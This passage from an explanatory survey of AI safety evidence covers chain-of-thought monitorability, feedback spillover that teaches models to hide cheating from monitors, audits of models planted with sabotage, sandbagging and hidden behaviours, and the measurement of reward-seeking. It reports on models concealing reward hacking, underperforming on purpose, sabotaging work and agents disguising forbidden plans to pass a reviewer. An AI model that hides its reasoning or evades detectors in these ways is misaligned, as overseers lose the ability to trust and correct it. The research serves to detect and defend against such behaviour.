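Comparing graders can miss small effects of seeing the reasoning. Redwood suggests that two graders without access to the reasoning might disagree on 3 percent of episodes just because their instructions are worded differently. If seeing the reasoning added another 1 percent of disagreement, it could be hard to distinguish from the effect of wording. By the usual statistical standards, a developer would need more than 400,000 episodes from each comparison to reliably distinguish a disagreement rate of 3.1 percent from one of 3.0 percent.

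An effect that small would hardly matter in most studies, but a frontier training run is enormous, and the model learns from the accumulated effect of all its rewards. Redwood Research guesses that the run might have involved ten trillion tokens. If the grader scored 1.5 percent of the run and used the reasoning in 1 percent of those scores, it would have put pressure on up to 1.5 billion tokens. That may be more than in almost all the published experiments on how quickly reinforcement learning damages monitorability. The estimate assumes that a hundred weak nudges have the same effect as one nudge a hundred times as strong. Redwood knows of no strong evidence against this, but the companies that run such training probably know much more about it.

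The g-mean² score can miss a different problem. Redwood imagines that the model mentions wanting power in its reasoning in 0.1 percent of the affected episodes, and that the grader marks down only those episodes. They would make up only 15 in every million episodes of the run (the review gives a figure ten times as high, which would match a rate of 1 percent). During training, the model might learn to stop mentioning the goal while still having it. If nothing else about its reasoning changed, its scores on theorems, impossible coding tasks and misleading prompts would stay the same.

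Redwood tentatively estimates a 3 percent chance that the exposure made the models suppress remarks about such goals or other concerning matters. OpenAI's staff may also have read enough of the training episodes to know that the models never wrote such remarks. They told Redwood that they thought suppression was unlikely but could not share their reasons. The evidence would not convince a reader who suspected OpenAI of reporting selectively, a problem that outside reviewers generally face when they assess developers' claims.

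Even in this scenario, a monitor would keep much of its value. A model that intended harm would probably still have to plan it in its chain of thought, where the monitor could catch it. But developers would learn less about the model's goals before it acts. Researchers reading its reasoning might be reassured to see no sign of a desire for power, even though training could have removed the sign without removing the desire. Later models that learned from its output might then inherit the problem.

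### Pressure on the final answer

Hiding the reasoning from graders does not fully protect it. *Optimizing The Final Output Can Obfuscate CoT* (2025), a research note, describes experiments in which the penalty depended only on the final output, yet the reasoning changed too. The researchers call this *feedback spillover*.

They trained Qwen3-4B, a small open model, on puzzles. In the simplest experiment, the model had to work out whether an object would set off a detector, then give its answer with a short explanation. The researchers penalised the word "detector" in the explanation. In some runs, the word also disappeared from the reasoning, which no grader had seen.

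In another experiment, the puzzle was impossible to solve honestly, so the model had to look up the expected answer or tamper with the program that checked its solution. The researchers penalised the phrase "ground truth", the checking program's name for the expected answer. The phrase almost vanished from the reasoning as well, but the model still looked up the answer as successfully as before. The model typically wrote "answer" instead, which a monitor could still understand, so the result is weaker evidence of concealment than it may seem.

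The researchers therefore replaced the banned phrase with a judge, a second model that penalised the first for admitting in its output that it had read the checking program. Early in training, the first model's reasoning mentioned reading the program. Later, the model often worked through the puzzle again in its reasoning without mentioning the program. It passed 82.6 percent of puzzles, compared with 93.8 percent without the penalty, so concealment seemed to lower the pass rate. But in a run four times as long, the pass rate was 87 percent and the reasoning contained even fewer signs that the model had read the program.

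The research note proposes two explanations. First, the same weights produce both the reasoning and the answer, so a model that learns to write harmless-looking answers may start to write harmless-looking text everywhere. Second, the answer depends on the reasoning before it. Reasoning that never mentions cheating makes a harmless-looking answer more likely, and training reinforces the reasoning that led to a well-rewarded answer.

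A simplified formula for one training step makes the second explanation clearer:

change in weights = (r_task + r_penalty) × (g_reasoning + g_answer)

Here r_task is the reward for solving the puzzle, and r_penalty is the (negative) reward for what the answer admits. The two g terms are the directions in which the weights must move to make this reasoning and this answer more likely. Multiplying out the brackets gives a term r_penalty × g_reasoning, so a penalty for the answer also makes the reasoning before it less likely. In the discussion below the note, the researchers suggest leaving that term out:

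change in weights = r_task × g_reasoning + (r_task + r_penalty) × g_answer

Only success at the task then shapes the reasoning. This does not address the first explanation, since the same weights still produce both texts. To address that, the researchers tried using one model for the reasoning and another for the answer. This sometimes kept "detector" in the reasoning, though results varied a lot between runs. In later experiments, the two remedies improved monitorability in two out of three settings without making the model worse at its task.

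These experiments were designed to produce spillover, and readers of the note raised sensible doubts about how far the results extend. A small model may hardly distinguish its reasoning from its answer, while a larger one might keep them separate. The cheating was also so simple that the model barely needed to think about it. A model that can succeed only by reasoning through a problem in writing should find it much harder to leave out the incriminating steps.

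Besides spillover, a penalty on KL divergence may indirectly make reasoning text less reliable. Golechha, Black and Bloom of AISI trained one model with this penalty and one without it in a coding environment, where both learned to exploit flaws despite instructions not to. The model trained with the penalty cheated without showing it in its reasoning, while the other model's reasoning matched its actions. With only two runs, the difference could be chance, but the penalty is so common that it deserves a larger test.

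Models can also inherit habits of reasoning. Anthropic fine-tuned Mythos Preview early in its training on transcripts from earlier Claude models, and some of those transcripts had passed through filters that could read the reasoning. The earlier models had learned from still older ones, going back to some that had an incentive to keep harmful content out of their reasoning. OpenAI also sometimes trains new models on the output of old ones. Redwood Research thinks that inheritance and spillover may well matter more than the small share of episodes in which OpenAI accidentally graded the reasoning, and that companies and campaigners should not focus too much on preventing direct exposure.

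## Methods that do supply evidence

Leaked reasoning, spillover and inherited habits all make a flawed model more likely to look good. A method can still supply evidence after an intervention if flawed models remain unlikely to pass it and someone has proved or measured how unlikely that is. A few methods come close to meeting both conditions, usually for a narrow claim.

### A guarantee that survives training

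A single method can both change an image classifier and prove something about it. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) describes how to build a smoothed version of any classifier. To label a picture, the smoothed classifier makes many copies with random noise added to every pixel, runs the original classifier on each copy and returns the most common label. The noise is much larger than the changes an attacker makes, so it tends to mask them.

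The guarantee takes the form of a radius:

R = (σ ÷ 2) × (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

Here σ is the size of the noise, p_A is the probability of the most common label across noisy copies, and p_B is the probability of the runner-up. Φ⁻¹ turns a probability into a position on the standard normal curve, so 0.9 becomes 1.28 and 0.1 becomes −1.28. If σ is 0.5 and the two probabilities are 0.9 and 0.1, the radius is 0.25 × 2.56, or about 0.64. No change smaller than that can alter the smoothed classifier's label. The size of a change is the square root of the sum of its squared pixel changes, so a change of size 0.64 could shift one pixel value by 64 percent of its range or a thousand pixel values by about 2 percent each.

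The proof works because changing the picture moves the whole cloud of noisy copies by the same amount. The old and new clouds overlap, which limits how far the winning label's share can fall. In the worst case, the share falls from 90 percent to 50 percent at a distance of 0.64, so the label still has a majority at any shorter distance.

The theorem assumes nothing about the original classifier, so developers can train it for a larger radius without weakening the proof. Ordinary adversarial training, by contrast, can weaken the search used to test the model. The remaining uncertainty comes from sampling. Nobody can compute p_A exactly for a neural network, so the method estimates it from many noisy copies of the input. Using more copies can make the chance of a false certificate as small as the developer wants.

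A small radius counts against the classifier. On ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, the best smoothed classifier for a radius of 0.5 labelled 67 percent of photographs correctly and had a guarantee at that radius for 49 percent. The best one for a radius of 2 labelled 57 percent correctly and had a guarantee at that radius for 19 percent.

The certificate shows that a label will stay the same, which is useful only if the label was right. Certifying good conduct is harder because no measure of distance between prompts groups together those that deserve the same response. Adding "not" to a request is a tiny edit that should change the answer. An attacker can also reword a harmful request until it shares almost no words with the original, even though both versions should get the same answer. *Bringing AI to Autonomous Systems* (2026) makes the more general point that judging whether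 an output is appropriate often requires interpreting its meaning and context. A certificate cannot prove that an answer is correct without a mathematical definition of a correct answer.

### Auditing models with planted flaws

When nobody can prove that a test works, researchers can try it on models they have deliberately made flawed. The share of flaws that auditors find is the detection rate, and the share of sound models that they wrongly accuse is the false-alarm rate. Together these give the likelihood ratio for an audit that finds nothing:

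likelihood ratio = (1 − false-alarm rate) ÷ (1 − detection rate)

In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) planted 14 hidden behaviours in copies of Llama 3.3 70B, an open model. One copy flattered every user, and another subtly favoured Russia's interests when discussing policy. The researchers taught each behaviour in two ways, through example conversations or documents describing it. They then trained each model not to confess, using either a simpler method or a more thorough one, which made 56 models in all. An automated investigator questioned each model and submitted ten guesses about its hidden behaviour. A grader counted the audit as a success if any guess was right.

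The investigator could always use ordinary chat, and in most conditions it had one other tool. In the table, "text completion" means that the audited model continued many openings that a helper model had written without the usual chat format. The last column gives the highest possible ratio, calculated as if there were no false alarms.

| Investigator's tools and the models audited | Audits that found the behaviour | Highest possible likelihood ratio if an audit finds nothing |
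|---|---|---|
| Chat only, all models | 35.5% | 1.6 |
| Text completion, all models | 58.0% | 2.4 |
| Text completion, models taught by documents, simpler anti-confession training | 86.6% | 7.5 |
| Average of all tools, models taught by conversations, thorough anti-confession training | 22.2% | 1.3 |

The same audit can therefore be fairly good evidence about one kind of model and almost none about another. On the hardest kind, no tool improved on plain chat by more than 2.1 percentage points. A developer doesn't know which kind its own model is, so Sheshadri and colleagues recommend testing audit tools on many kinds of flawed model.

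Other audits had higher detection rates but tested fewer models. Sheshadri and colleagues report that in 2025, three of four human teams found the reward-hacking objective that Marks and colleagues had hidden in a model. An automated agent in Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* found seven of ten planted behaviours.

All 56 models in AuditBench were flawed, so the benchmark cannot measure false alarms. The investigator would submit ten guesses even for a model with no flaws, and someone would have to check them before calling the audit clean.

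In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three versions of Claude Sonnet 4.5 to sabotage work at Anthropic and mixed them with two harmless versions. An automated agent produced about 2,100 test conversations with each model. A researcher who did not know which models were which then had two hours to study the results, and he classified all five correctly. He put the chance that a model was trying to harm the company above 97 percent for each saboteur and below 50 percent for each harmless model.

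The automated agent alone had caught only one saboteur. It usually flagged the incriminating conversations of the other two correctly, but it lost those findings when it averaged the scores and wrote its summary. The researcher found them by reading the highest-scoring conversations.

This is good evidence that Anthropic's audit can catch a model that sabotages openly, but the researchers had not trained these models to hide. The result also gives only a rough idea of the detection rate, because an audit that catches just 37 percent of models like these would still catch three out of three about 5 percent of the time.

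A much longer investigation can fail when a model does hide what it can do, which is called *sandbagging*. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) tested whether auditors could detect it. At AISI, one team trained two models to underperform unless a prompt contained a password, and gave three harmless models distracting habits such as overusing double negatives. A second team had 160 person-hours to tell them apart. It flagged all three harmless models and one sandbagger, and cleared only the other sandbagger.

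### Whether planted flaws resemble natural ones

A detection rate from planted flaws applies to a real model only if real flaws are about as easy to find. Sheshadri and colleagues warn that their planted flaws may be easier to find, because fine-tuning for one behaviour changes a small and recognisable part of a model, while a flaw that emerges during ordinary training may be more spread out.

Planting a flaw can also damage the model in ways that make an audit harder. *How to train your model organism* (Wang, Bau and Wallace, 2026) examined 80 small models that other researchers had trained to follow a hidden rule when making yes-or-no decisions. The models scored about 86 percent as well as the original model on general conversation. Their written reasoning scored 47 on a scale where 100 means that a judge cannot tell it from the original's. Wang and colleagues planted the same rules again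 by training on pairs of better and worse answers, and recovered much of the lost quality.

The researchers then repeated the audits. One tool, the logit lens, shows which words a model's intermediate layers point towards. It improved most on the models whose general abilities had recovered most. In a second collection of 19 models, it also worked better on those that remained closer to the original, with a correlation of 0.76 between its success and their general knowledge. Tests on damaged models would therefore have made this tool look worse than it is. In some models, training on documents instead made the planted behaviour too easy to detect, because it left traces of that behaviour in their internal activity even on unrelated text.

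Wang and colleagues recommend checking the general abilities and naturalness of a model with a planted flaw, as well as the flaw itself. They also suggest averaging the model's weights with those of the original model, which reduces the side effects of planting the flaw but can weaken the flaw too. These steps make a planted flaw more realistic, but they can't establish that it resembles an undiscovered one.

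Another approach is to study behaviours that nobody planted. In *Evaluating Explanations of LLM Behavior in the Wild with Counterfactual Experiments*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) looked for unexpected behaviour in ordinary models and edited the prompts to find its cause. They tested whether automated agents could predict the effect of each edit. Agents with tools for reading internal activity did no better than agents that only read the transcript. Similar tools had helped somewhat on the easier models in AuditBench, where the flaws were planted, so success on planted flaws may not carry over to behaviours that nobody planted.

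### Separating good conduct from pleasing the grader

A model whose goal is to do its job well and one whose goal is a high score will behave identically whenever the grader rewards good work, so more tests of the same kind cannot tell them apart. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), a joint study by OpenAI and Apollo Research, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues therefore changed what a model believed about its grader and measured whether its behaviour changed accordingly.

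A statement in the prompt might only make the model suspicious, so the researchers fine-tuned it on invented articles and textbook passages that presented a claim as fact, such as that graders reward list comprehensions (a compact way to write a loop in Python). If the model then writes more list comprehensions, it may be trying to please the grader. But it may also have concluded that users like them, or it may write them more often simply because the training text mentioned them so much.

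To rule out these explanations, the researchers set the grader against another authority. One copy of the model learned that the grader prefers comprehensions and the developer prefers ordinary loops. A second copy learned the reverse. The measure is

grader gap = rate(grader prefers f, developer prefers the opposite) − rate(grader prefers the opposite, developer prefers f)

where *f* is the feature, here comprehensions, and the rate is how often the model chooses it over the opposite. If the first copy wrote comprehensions 80 percent of the time and the second 30 percent, the gap would be 50 points. A model that followed the developer would have a negative gap, and a model that ignored both would have a gap near zero.

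The researchers applied this to versions of OpenAI's o3 from a reinforcement learning run aimed at capabilities, without safety training. The grader gap tended to grow over the run, while gaps between other authorities, such as users and developers, stayed small. In one test of honesty, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool that it needed to finish the task. Whether the version from late in the run kept its promise depended heavily on whether it believed the grader rewarded honesty or finishing at any cost. The early version's behavior changed much less with this belief.

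Højmark and colleagues checked the measure on models whose tendencies they knew. Redwood Research had trained a version of gpt-oss-120b to reward hack, and its average gap was 86 points, compared with 33 for the unmodified model. A second reward hacker, based on Kimi K2.5, showed a much smaller increase, which matched Redwood's view that it had learned reward hacking less deeply. The researchers also trained one model to defer to the user, one to defer to the grader and one to defer to OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, the measure identified the right authority for each.

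A large gap is good evidence that a model is seeking reward, and a developer could measure the gap before and after safety training. If the training only taught the model that graders reward honesty, the gap should remain. A small gap is harder to interpret, because the invented documents may have failed to change the model's beliefs. Nobody has established what size of gap would be safe, and a gap of zero may be rare, given that an unmodified model had a gap of 33 points. The method also requires permission to fine-tune the model, which outside assessors often lack.

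### Training with and without an intervention

A similar comparison can show what an intervention did. A developer trains two copies of a model that differ only in the intervention and gives both the same test. A difference in their results that is larger than the usual variation between training runs is evidence that the intervention had an effect. Researchers used this design when they filtered biology texts, and OpenAI used it when it repeated GPT-5.4 Instant's training.

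The comparison model has to match the audited model in every respect except the one being tested. In Treutlein and colleagues' audit, even the two harmless models misbehaved more than the released Sonnet 4.5, apparently because of their additional training. Compared with the harmless models, two of the three saboteurs had average scores that looked ordinary. If the researchers had compared the saboteurs only with the released model, all three would have stood out immediately, and the audit would have seemed much better at detecting sabotage than it was.

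Comparing a treated copy of a model with an untreated copy gives strong evidence about the intervention and weaker evidence about the finished model. Suppose the untreated copy deceives users in 20 percent of trials and the treated copy in 2 percent. The developer has good reason to believe that the training works, but the model still deceives people. The test must also measure the same thing in both copies, which it may not do if the intervention has taught the treated copy to recognise tests.

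### Retraining to reveal hidden ability

Completing a task shows that a model can do it, but failing doesn't show that it can't, because the model may have held back. *What Lies Beyond Perception* (2026) argues that behavioural tests can therefore set a lower limit on a model's abilities, but no upper limit unless the model cooperates.

Retraining can partly replace that cooperation. In the second phase of the sandbagging game, Taylor and colleagues let the auditors train the models on correct answers from a stronger model. Training on a single correct answer to a test question restored the full performance of both sandbaggers. One example can hardly teach a model a whole subject, so a large jump in performance suggests that the model already had the ability.

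But some harmless models improved too, and the auditors still classified only two of the five correctly. This may not matter to a developer deciding how much protection a model needs, who can use the higher score whatever caused it. Taylor and colleagues therefore recommend this training for removing possible sandbagging, although it is less reliable for detecting sandbagging.

The example has to come from a test on which the model is sandbagging. Training the models on other tasks did not restore their performance on the sandbagged tests, and neither did training them not to refuse. Taylor and colleagues caution that models locked with a password may be easier to unlock than a model that decides for itself to hold back. All the tests had clear correct answers, which a developer may not have for a task such as planning an attack.

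*The Promise of White-Box Tools for Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* expresses doubt that training on examples can test a model's conduct as it can test its knowledge. Training on a correct chemistry answer can bring out knowledge that the model was hiding. But training on an example of honesty may make the model more honest, so the developer would learn little about how honest it was before.

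### Replaying real work

Conversations from real use lack many of the clues that reveal an invented test to the model. The developer takes a transcript, cuts it off just before one of the AI's turns and has the new model write that turn. A response that deletes a colleague's files or lies about having fixed an error would count against the model. Anthropic's sycophancy test for Opus 4.5 had a similar design.

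Treutlein and colleagues replayed turns from coding sessions by their own staff and by outside users. The harmless models never committed blatant sabotage. All three saboteurs sometimes did in the staff sessions, but in the outside sessions the two that had learned from subtler examples did so less than 1 percent of the time. Sabotage was even rarer on other coding tasks, with different software around the model. Anyone who replayed only outside work could easily have missed the problem, so the transcripts need to come from the setting that the safety claim covers.

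The grader also limits the method, because an honest mistake can look like quiet sabotage in a single turn. When Treutlein and colleagues had a model look for subtle flaws that might indicate sabotage, it found some in the harmless models' work too.

Public collections of real conversations exist. *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone* (2026) describes WildBench, a benchmark that draws on more than a million logs of chatbot conversations. But logs record what people did with earlier models. They contain few of the rare situations that worry developers most, and replaying one turn does not show how the next fifty would have gone. The new model might also detect that a different model wrote the earlier replies.

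### Ten repairs as a track record

A developer may instead argue that its method has worked many times and will probably work again. The strength of this argument depends on whether the earlier successes showed up on held-out tests, whether anyone counted the failures, and how closely the new case resembles the old ones.

The best recent example is Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*. For each of ten failures, including deception, sycophancy and reward hacking, teams of AI agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 invented training methods and tried them on a small open model. The agents saw their scores on three to five benchmarks, but not the test questions. For each benchmark, the score was the share of the possible improvement that a method achieved:

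share achieved = (new score − original score) ÷ (perfect score − original score)

The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of these shares, so a method that left even one benchmark unimproved scored zero. This made it hard to succeed by exploiting the weaknesses of a single test.

The researchers kept another benchmark from the agents altogether. For all ten failures, the model trained with the agents' highest-scoring method did better on it than the untrained model. The researchers also used this benchmark to choose which leading methods to test further, so it was no longer independent evidence about those methods. They therefore tested them with Petri, an automated audit that had not been used to choose any method. The trained models did better than the untrained model on Petri for almost every failure and conversation length. The improvements also carried over when the researchers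 applied the methods to models up to 4.7 times larger.

This is unusually strong evidence that training can generalise beyond the tests it targets. The variety of benchmarks mattered, because aiming at only one did not produce a method that generalised.

Chen and colleagues chose ten problems that other researchers had studied widely and already knew how to measure, and the agents succeeded on all ten. If the problems were a random sample of the failures that developers will face, this result would put the success rate above about 74 percent, with 95 percent confidence. But the sample was not random, and the results are not fully independent, because the same agents worked on all ten problems, often with similar methods. The results support a claim that such agents will probably reduce the next well-measured failure in a small model, though not necessarily to a safe level. They are much weaker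 evidence about a new or rare failure for which no benchmark exists.

Cheating could have made the results unreliable, and a monitor found it in 39 of the 1,601 attempts, or 2.4 percent. Most of these agents resubmitted an unchanged method, hoping for a luckier score. Others imitated a benchmark's format in their training data or disguised a forbidden plan to get it past the reviewer. None of the methods that Chen and colleagues reported came from these attempts, but the agents were not trying hard to avoid detection, and agents that tried harder might succeed.

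In a further experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 devised training data for an early version of Opus 4.8, a more capable model. After about 60 hours, its best version scored 65 percent on a Petri audit, compared with 72 percent for the released model. This is impressive for about 2,400 training examples, but it is weaker evidence of safety than the main experiment because this time the agent was trying to raise the Petri score itself. Chen and colleagues did reject methods that made the model more aware of being tested, though.

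They did not test whether the improvements survive extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks, so a company that applied the repair early in training would have to test the model again at the end.

### What input-output tests cannot certify

The results of even a perfect test may not hold after the model's next update. Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues (2026) proved in *Hair-Trigger Alignment* that no amount of testing a model's answers can guarantee that it will still behave well after one more training step, even one on harmless data.

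The proof uses the fact that different weights can produce exactly the same behaviour. For example, a tiny model that multiplies its input by two weights in turn returns the input unchanged whether the weights are 1 and 1 or 10 and 0.1. Nobody could tell these two models apart by their answers. But one small training step changes the product of the weights in proportion to the sum of their squares, which is 2 for the first model and about 100 for the second, so training on the same example changes the second model's behaviour about 50 times as much.

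A large network's weights can be rearranged in far more ways than a small one's without changing the network's answers. Bakman and colleagues showed that, with some of these arrangements, a single training step makes the network give a chosen forbidden answer, and that more such answers can be hidden in larger networks.

They also trained real language models to be fragile in this way. A fragile version of Llama 3.2 3B initially gave safe responses to 95 percent of the harmful requests in AdvBench, close to the original's 98 percent. After one training step on 32 ordinary instructions, its share fell to 9 percent, while the same step hardly changed the original. One step on mathematics problems did little harm, so the effect depended on the data. The researchers could not produce the effect with a much smaller step.

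Bakman and colleagues built this fragility deliberately and do not claim that it is common in normal training. The result gives little reason to expect a sudden collapse in any particular model, but it does show that an assurance claim based on a model's answers covers only the version tested. A developer that plans to update a model could also test a copy after a typical update, which would give some evidence about similar updates.

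Even when the model never changes, rare triggers limit what tests can show, because a random sample of prompts can easily miss them. *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* (2026) proves that, under its assumptions, choosing each prompt based on earlier answers does not overcome this limit. Access to the model's internal activity can overcome it if that activity carries a signal of the hidden state.

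For catastrophic harms, testing alone would require an impractical number of trials. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) notes that engineers of systems that could cause severe harm typically have to show failure probabilities of around one in a billion. By the rule of three, that would take about three billion trials without a failure. The review adds that no known method can demonstrate such low probabilities for conventional safety-critical systems by testing inputs and outputs alone.

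### Keeping a detector out of training

These limits make detectors that read a model's internal activity more valuable. The usual kind is a *probe*, a simple classifier trained to recognise, for example, the activity that accompanies a lie. A developer can keep a good probe for testing or use it as a training signal, and safety researchers disagree about which is better.

The case for keeping a misalignment detector back for validation rests on the earlier argument that discarding models that fail a test preserves the test's value. But *validating against a misalignment detector is very different* concedes that this helps little when aligned models are rare and the detector is poor. If only 1 percent of training ideas produce an aligned model, and aligned models are only twice as likely as misaligned ones to pass, a model that passes still has only a 2 percent chance of being aligned. With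 seven such detectors whose mistakes were independent, an aligned model would be 2⁷, or 128, times as likely to pass them all, and a model that did so would have about a 56 percent chance of being aligned. If the detectors all made the same mistakes, seven would be no better than one.

*It is reasonable to research how to use model internals in training* defends research on using detectors as training signals. Developers already train on imperfect measures of behaviour, and some goals, such as doing the right thing for the right reason, may be easier to specify using the model's internals. The post also questions whether current probes are good enough to be worth protecting, since its author does not yet trust any lie detector. If they are not, keeping probes out of training preserves little evidence and may give up a chance to make the model safer.

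Critics reply in the comments that a developer who trains on behaviour can still check the reasoning text, and one who trains on the reasoning text can still check the internal activity. Training on the internal activity, they argue, may leave the developer nothing to check. They also fear that companies will adopt any useful technique unless someone has already shown that it hides misbehaviour.

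Both sides accept that details matter. The post suggests that training against a fixed probe may be less dangerous than repeatedly retraining the probe to keep up with the model. With a fixed probe, the model may shift the relevant activity just enough to escape the probe, and a new probe could find it again. Repeated retraining pushes the model towards activity that no such probe can read. *Training on interpretability probes is bad in proportion to...* proposes asking whether the features a detector relies on are harder for training to change than the misbehaviour. If they are, training should remove the misbehaviour first. The post suggests that almost nobody who trains on probes can give good reasons to believe this.

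Redwood Research's *To be legible, evidence of misalignment probably has to be behavioral* points out that a developer who can detect misalignment can also compare ways of preventing it, or even train against the detector, and that this is more useful when the detector is more robust. Comparing methods puts less pressure on the detector than training against it.

One compromise is to train on one signal and reserve another for evaluation. *Probe-based Fine-tuning for reducing Toxicity* (2025) describes an experiment that trains a small model against one group of probes for toxic language, then tests whether independently trained probes can still detect it. This approach works only if training on the first signal leaves the second intact. *Held out monitors sometimes degrade even when not trained* reports preliminary experiments in which the reserved signal sometimes became less reliable.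 Training against either a monitor that reads text or a probe for deception could weaken the other.

The post recommends that anyone who relies on a reserved detector should have evidence, or at least a theoretical reason, that it still works. A developer could get that evidence by putting a model with a planted flaw through the same training as the real one, finding the cases where it still misbehaves, and measuring what share of them the reserved detector catches. If that share were much lower than before the training, the detector finding no problems in the real model would be only weak evidence of safety, even though nobody had trained against the detector.

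## How safety claims come to count measures as evidence

Keeping a detector out of training is a sensible precaution, but announcing it tells readers little about the model unless the developer also reports what the detector found and how often it catches a known fault. Public safety claims contain many statements that describe a measure and leave readers to assume it worked.

### What people did and how the system behaves

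Safety engineers distinguish between *process evidence*, which is about what people did while building and checking a system, and *product evidence*, which is about the system itself. A report that experts attacked a model for 500 hours is process evidence, while a report that they twice got it to help with a weapon is product evidence.

Engineers have long disagreed about how well the methods used to develop software predict its safety. Many standards for safety-critical software prescribe development methods, with stricter methods where a failure would do more harm. In 2006, Ibrahim Habli and Tim Kelly of the University of York objected that following such methods does not establish how often the finished system will fail. They still wanted evidence about the development process, mainly to show that the evidence about the finished system is trustworthy. For example, a test report is of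 little use if nobody knows which version the engineers tested.

Safety cases grew out of a similar dissatisfaction. Regulators of energy, petrochemicals and transport used to ask mainly whether a design followed specific rules. Buhl and colleagues recount that after a series of accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s, critics objected that this approach did not encourage developers to assess their systems' safety comprehensively. A safety case starts from the assumption that the system is unsafe, and the developer has to argue otherwise. The developer sets an objective, such as keeping the yearly chance that the system causes a disaster with at least 1,000 deaths below one in ten million. The developer also states the scope, meaning the conditions in which the claim holds, and argues from its evidence that the system meets the objective.

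Most large AI companies also have a safety framework, a policy that sets out how they will test their models and what protections they will add. According to Buhl and colleagues, a safety case that shows a company followed its framework must also explain why following it keeps the risk acceptable.

In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) make the opposite criticism of safety cases for the most capable AI models, which is that they usually start too late. The developer finishes a model, tests it and argues that it is safe because the tests found nothing wrong. They point out that aircraft engines are safe because of engineering decisions made throughout development, and that bird-strike testing is only one step among many. A safety case written at the end can become "paper safety", a document that rubber-stamps a decision.

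This criticism makes process sound more important than product, but the comparison with engines only partly applies to AI models. Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach*, agree that testing is not enough. Engineers also need to know how a system works, how it fails and why it has the properties they require. They can know this about traditional software, but not about a language model. An engineer can calculate how much more force a thicker fan blade will withstand, but nobody can calculate what another 10,000 examples of refusals will do to a model. However carefully developers decide to add those examples, they still need to test whether doing so worked.

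How well process predicts product therefore depends on how well people understand the connection between them, which for most safety training is poorly. Bloomfield and Rushby conclude that developers should treat AI components as untrusted black boxes and surround them with external checks, which must be demonstrably more reliable than the systems they monitor. Demonstrating that reliability also requires product evidence about the checks.

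### A claim in three parts

Suppose a company announces that its new model was "trained to resist misuse, protected by classifiers, and passed our tests". Readers may take these claims as three independent reasons to think the model is safe.

The first part describes a measure, and any developer that trains a model to resist misuse can say the same, even if the training failed. The second part also describes a measure, and a company can be wrong about whether it is fully in place. A security blogger's commentary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), notes that Anthropic disclosed a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in its classifiers. The company then retroactively changed one of its ratings for chemical and biological risk to a worse one.

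Only the third part reports an observation of the model. To judge how strong this evidence is, readers first need to know whether the model could have failed the test, which depends on how often unsafe models fail it and whether the company decided beforehand what would count as failing. Anthropic tested a helpful-only version of Claude Mythos 5.1 on running deceptive influence campaigns, and the model scored in the range the company associates with its higher risk tier. Anthropic called the result inconclusive because the targets were simulated people and the model had nearly reached the top of the scale. These objections to the test are reasonable, and a very low score might still have been reassuring. But if a high score doesn't count as a failure, readers need to know what result would have.

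The reader also needs to know whether the company trained the model on the test or on close imitations of it, or chose this version of the model for its score, because any of these makes a pass weaker evidence of safety.

Finally, the company may count the same measure twice in its announcement. If it tested the model with its classifiers on, the result already includes their effect, so they are not a further reason for confidence. If it tested the model without them, they may add protection, but nobody has measured how much. The company may also count the training twice, first as a reason to expect a safe model and then as the cause of the passed test.

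| Part of the claim | What it is | What would make it stronger evidence |
|---|---|---|
| "Trained to resist misuse" | A measure | A comparison with an untrained copy, on a test that the training did not imitate |
| "Protected by classifiers" | A measure | The share of attacks that succeed with and without the classifiers, and records showing that they were running |
| "Passed our tests" | Evidence of unknown strength | The pass mark, the number of trials, and how often models with known faults pass |

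This error can be large. Suppose a reader starts with a 20 percent estimate that the model is unsafe and treats each of the announcement's three parts as three times as likely to be true of a safe model. Together, the parts favor safety by a factor of 27, which lowers the estimate to 0.9 percent. But the company could have said the first two parts just as truthfully about an unsafe model, and in the worked example of training against a test, the passed test had a likelihood ratio of only 1.1 once the developer had trained against it. Even if the reader has good outside reasons to think that the training halved the original risk, the chance that the model is unsafe is still 9.2 percent, ten times the reader's 0.9 percent.

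Real announcements are often more careful. OpenAI wrote that GPT-6 Astra, which it had trained with new techniques, is "significantly more robust to jailbreaks than GPT‑5.6 Sol". It based this comparison on offline tests and on a programme of jailbreak testing and "remediation", rather than on the training itself. But remediation means repairing what the testers find, so results from before a repair describe an earlier version. Even a large improvement over an older model doesn't show that the new one is safe enough for a given use.

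### What ten models' public records contain

Readers who want to check such claims often can't, because nobody has published the relevant result. Ulurmak and Kurban (2026), in *EvalSafetyGap*, collected public evidence on ten models, four closed and six with downloadable weights. They looked for seven indicators: capability, resistance to a single attack attempt, resistance to 100 attempts, sycophancy, privacy, transparency and auditability.

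They found single-attempt results for seven of the ten models, but results for 100 attempts for only two, Claude Opus 4.5 and DeepSeek V3.2. Real attackers can usually try again. On a scale where 1 is best, Opus 4.5 scored 0.95 against one attempt and 0.37 against 100. The second score could not be predicted from the first, because the effect of more attempts depends on whether their outcomes are independent. If they are, a model that resists 95 percent of single attempts will withstand fewer than 1 percent of attackers who try 100 times. If the same few attacks always work and the rest never do, more attempts may make little difference.

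Ulurmak and Kurban filled many of the gaps with estimates. Their table of scores marks 13 of the 70 values as estimated, but their separate list of sources marks 27. The original tests also used different prompts, judges and definitions of success. Ulurmak and Kurban therefore present the audit as an illustration and warn against using it to rank models.

The audit also shows how a measure can end up counted in a safety score. Its composite score combines behaviour with transparency and auditability, which concern what a developer discloses. The developer-controlled models average 0.68 on the behavioural indicators and the downloadable ones 0.57. The averages on the disclosure indicators are 0.63 and 0.36, a gap more than twice as large. Anyone who saw only the composite could mistake better disclosure for better behaviour. Disclosure helps outsiders check a safety claim but does not make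 it true, so Ulurmak and Kurban recommend reporting behaviour and disclosure separately.

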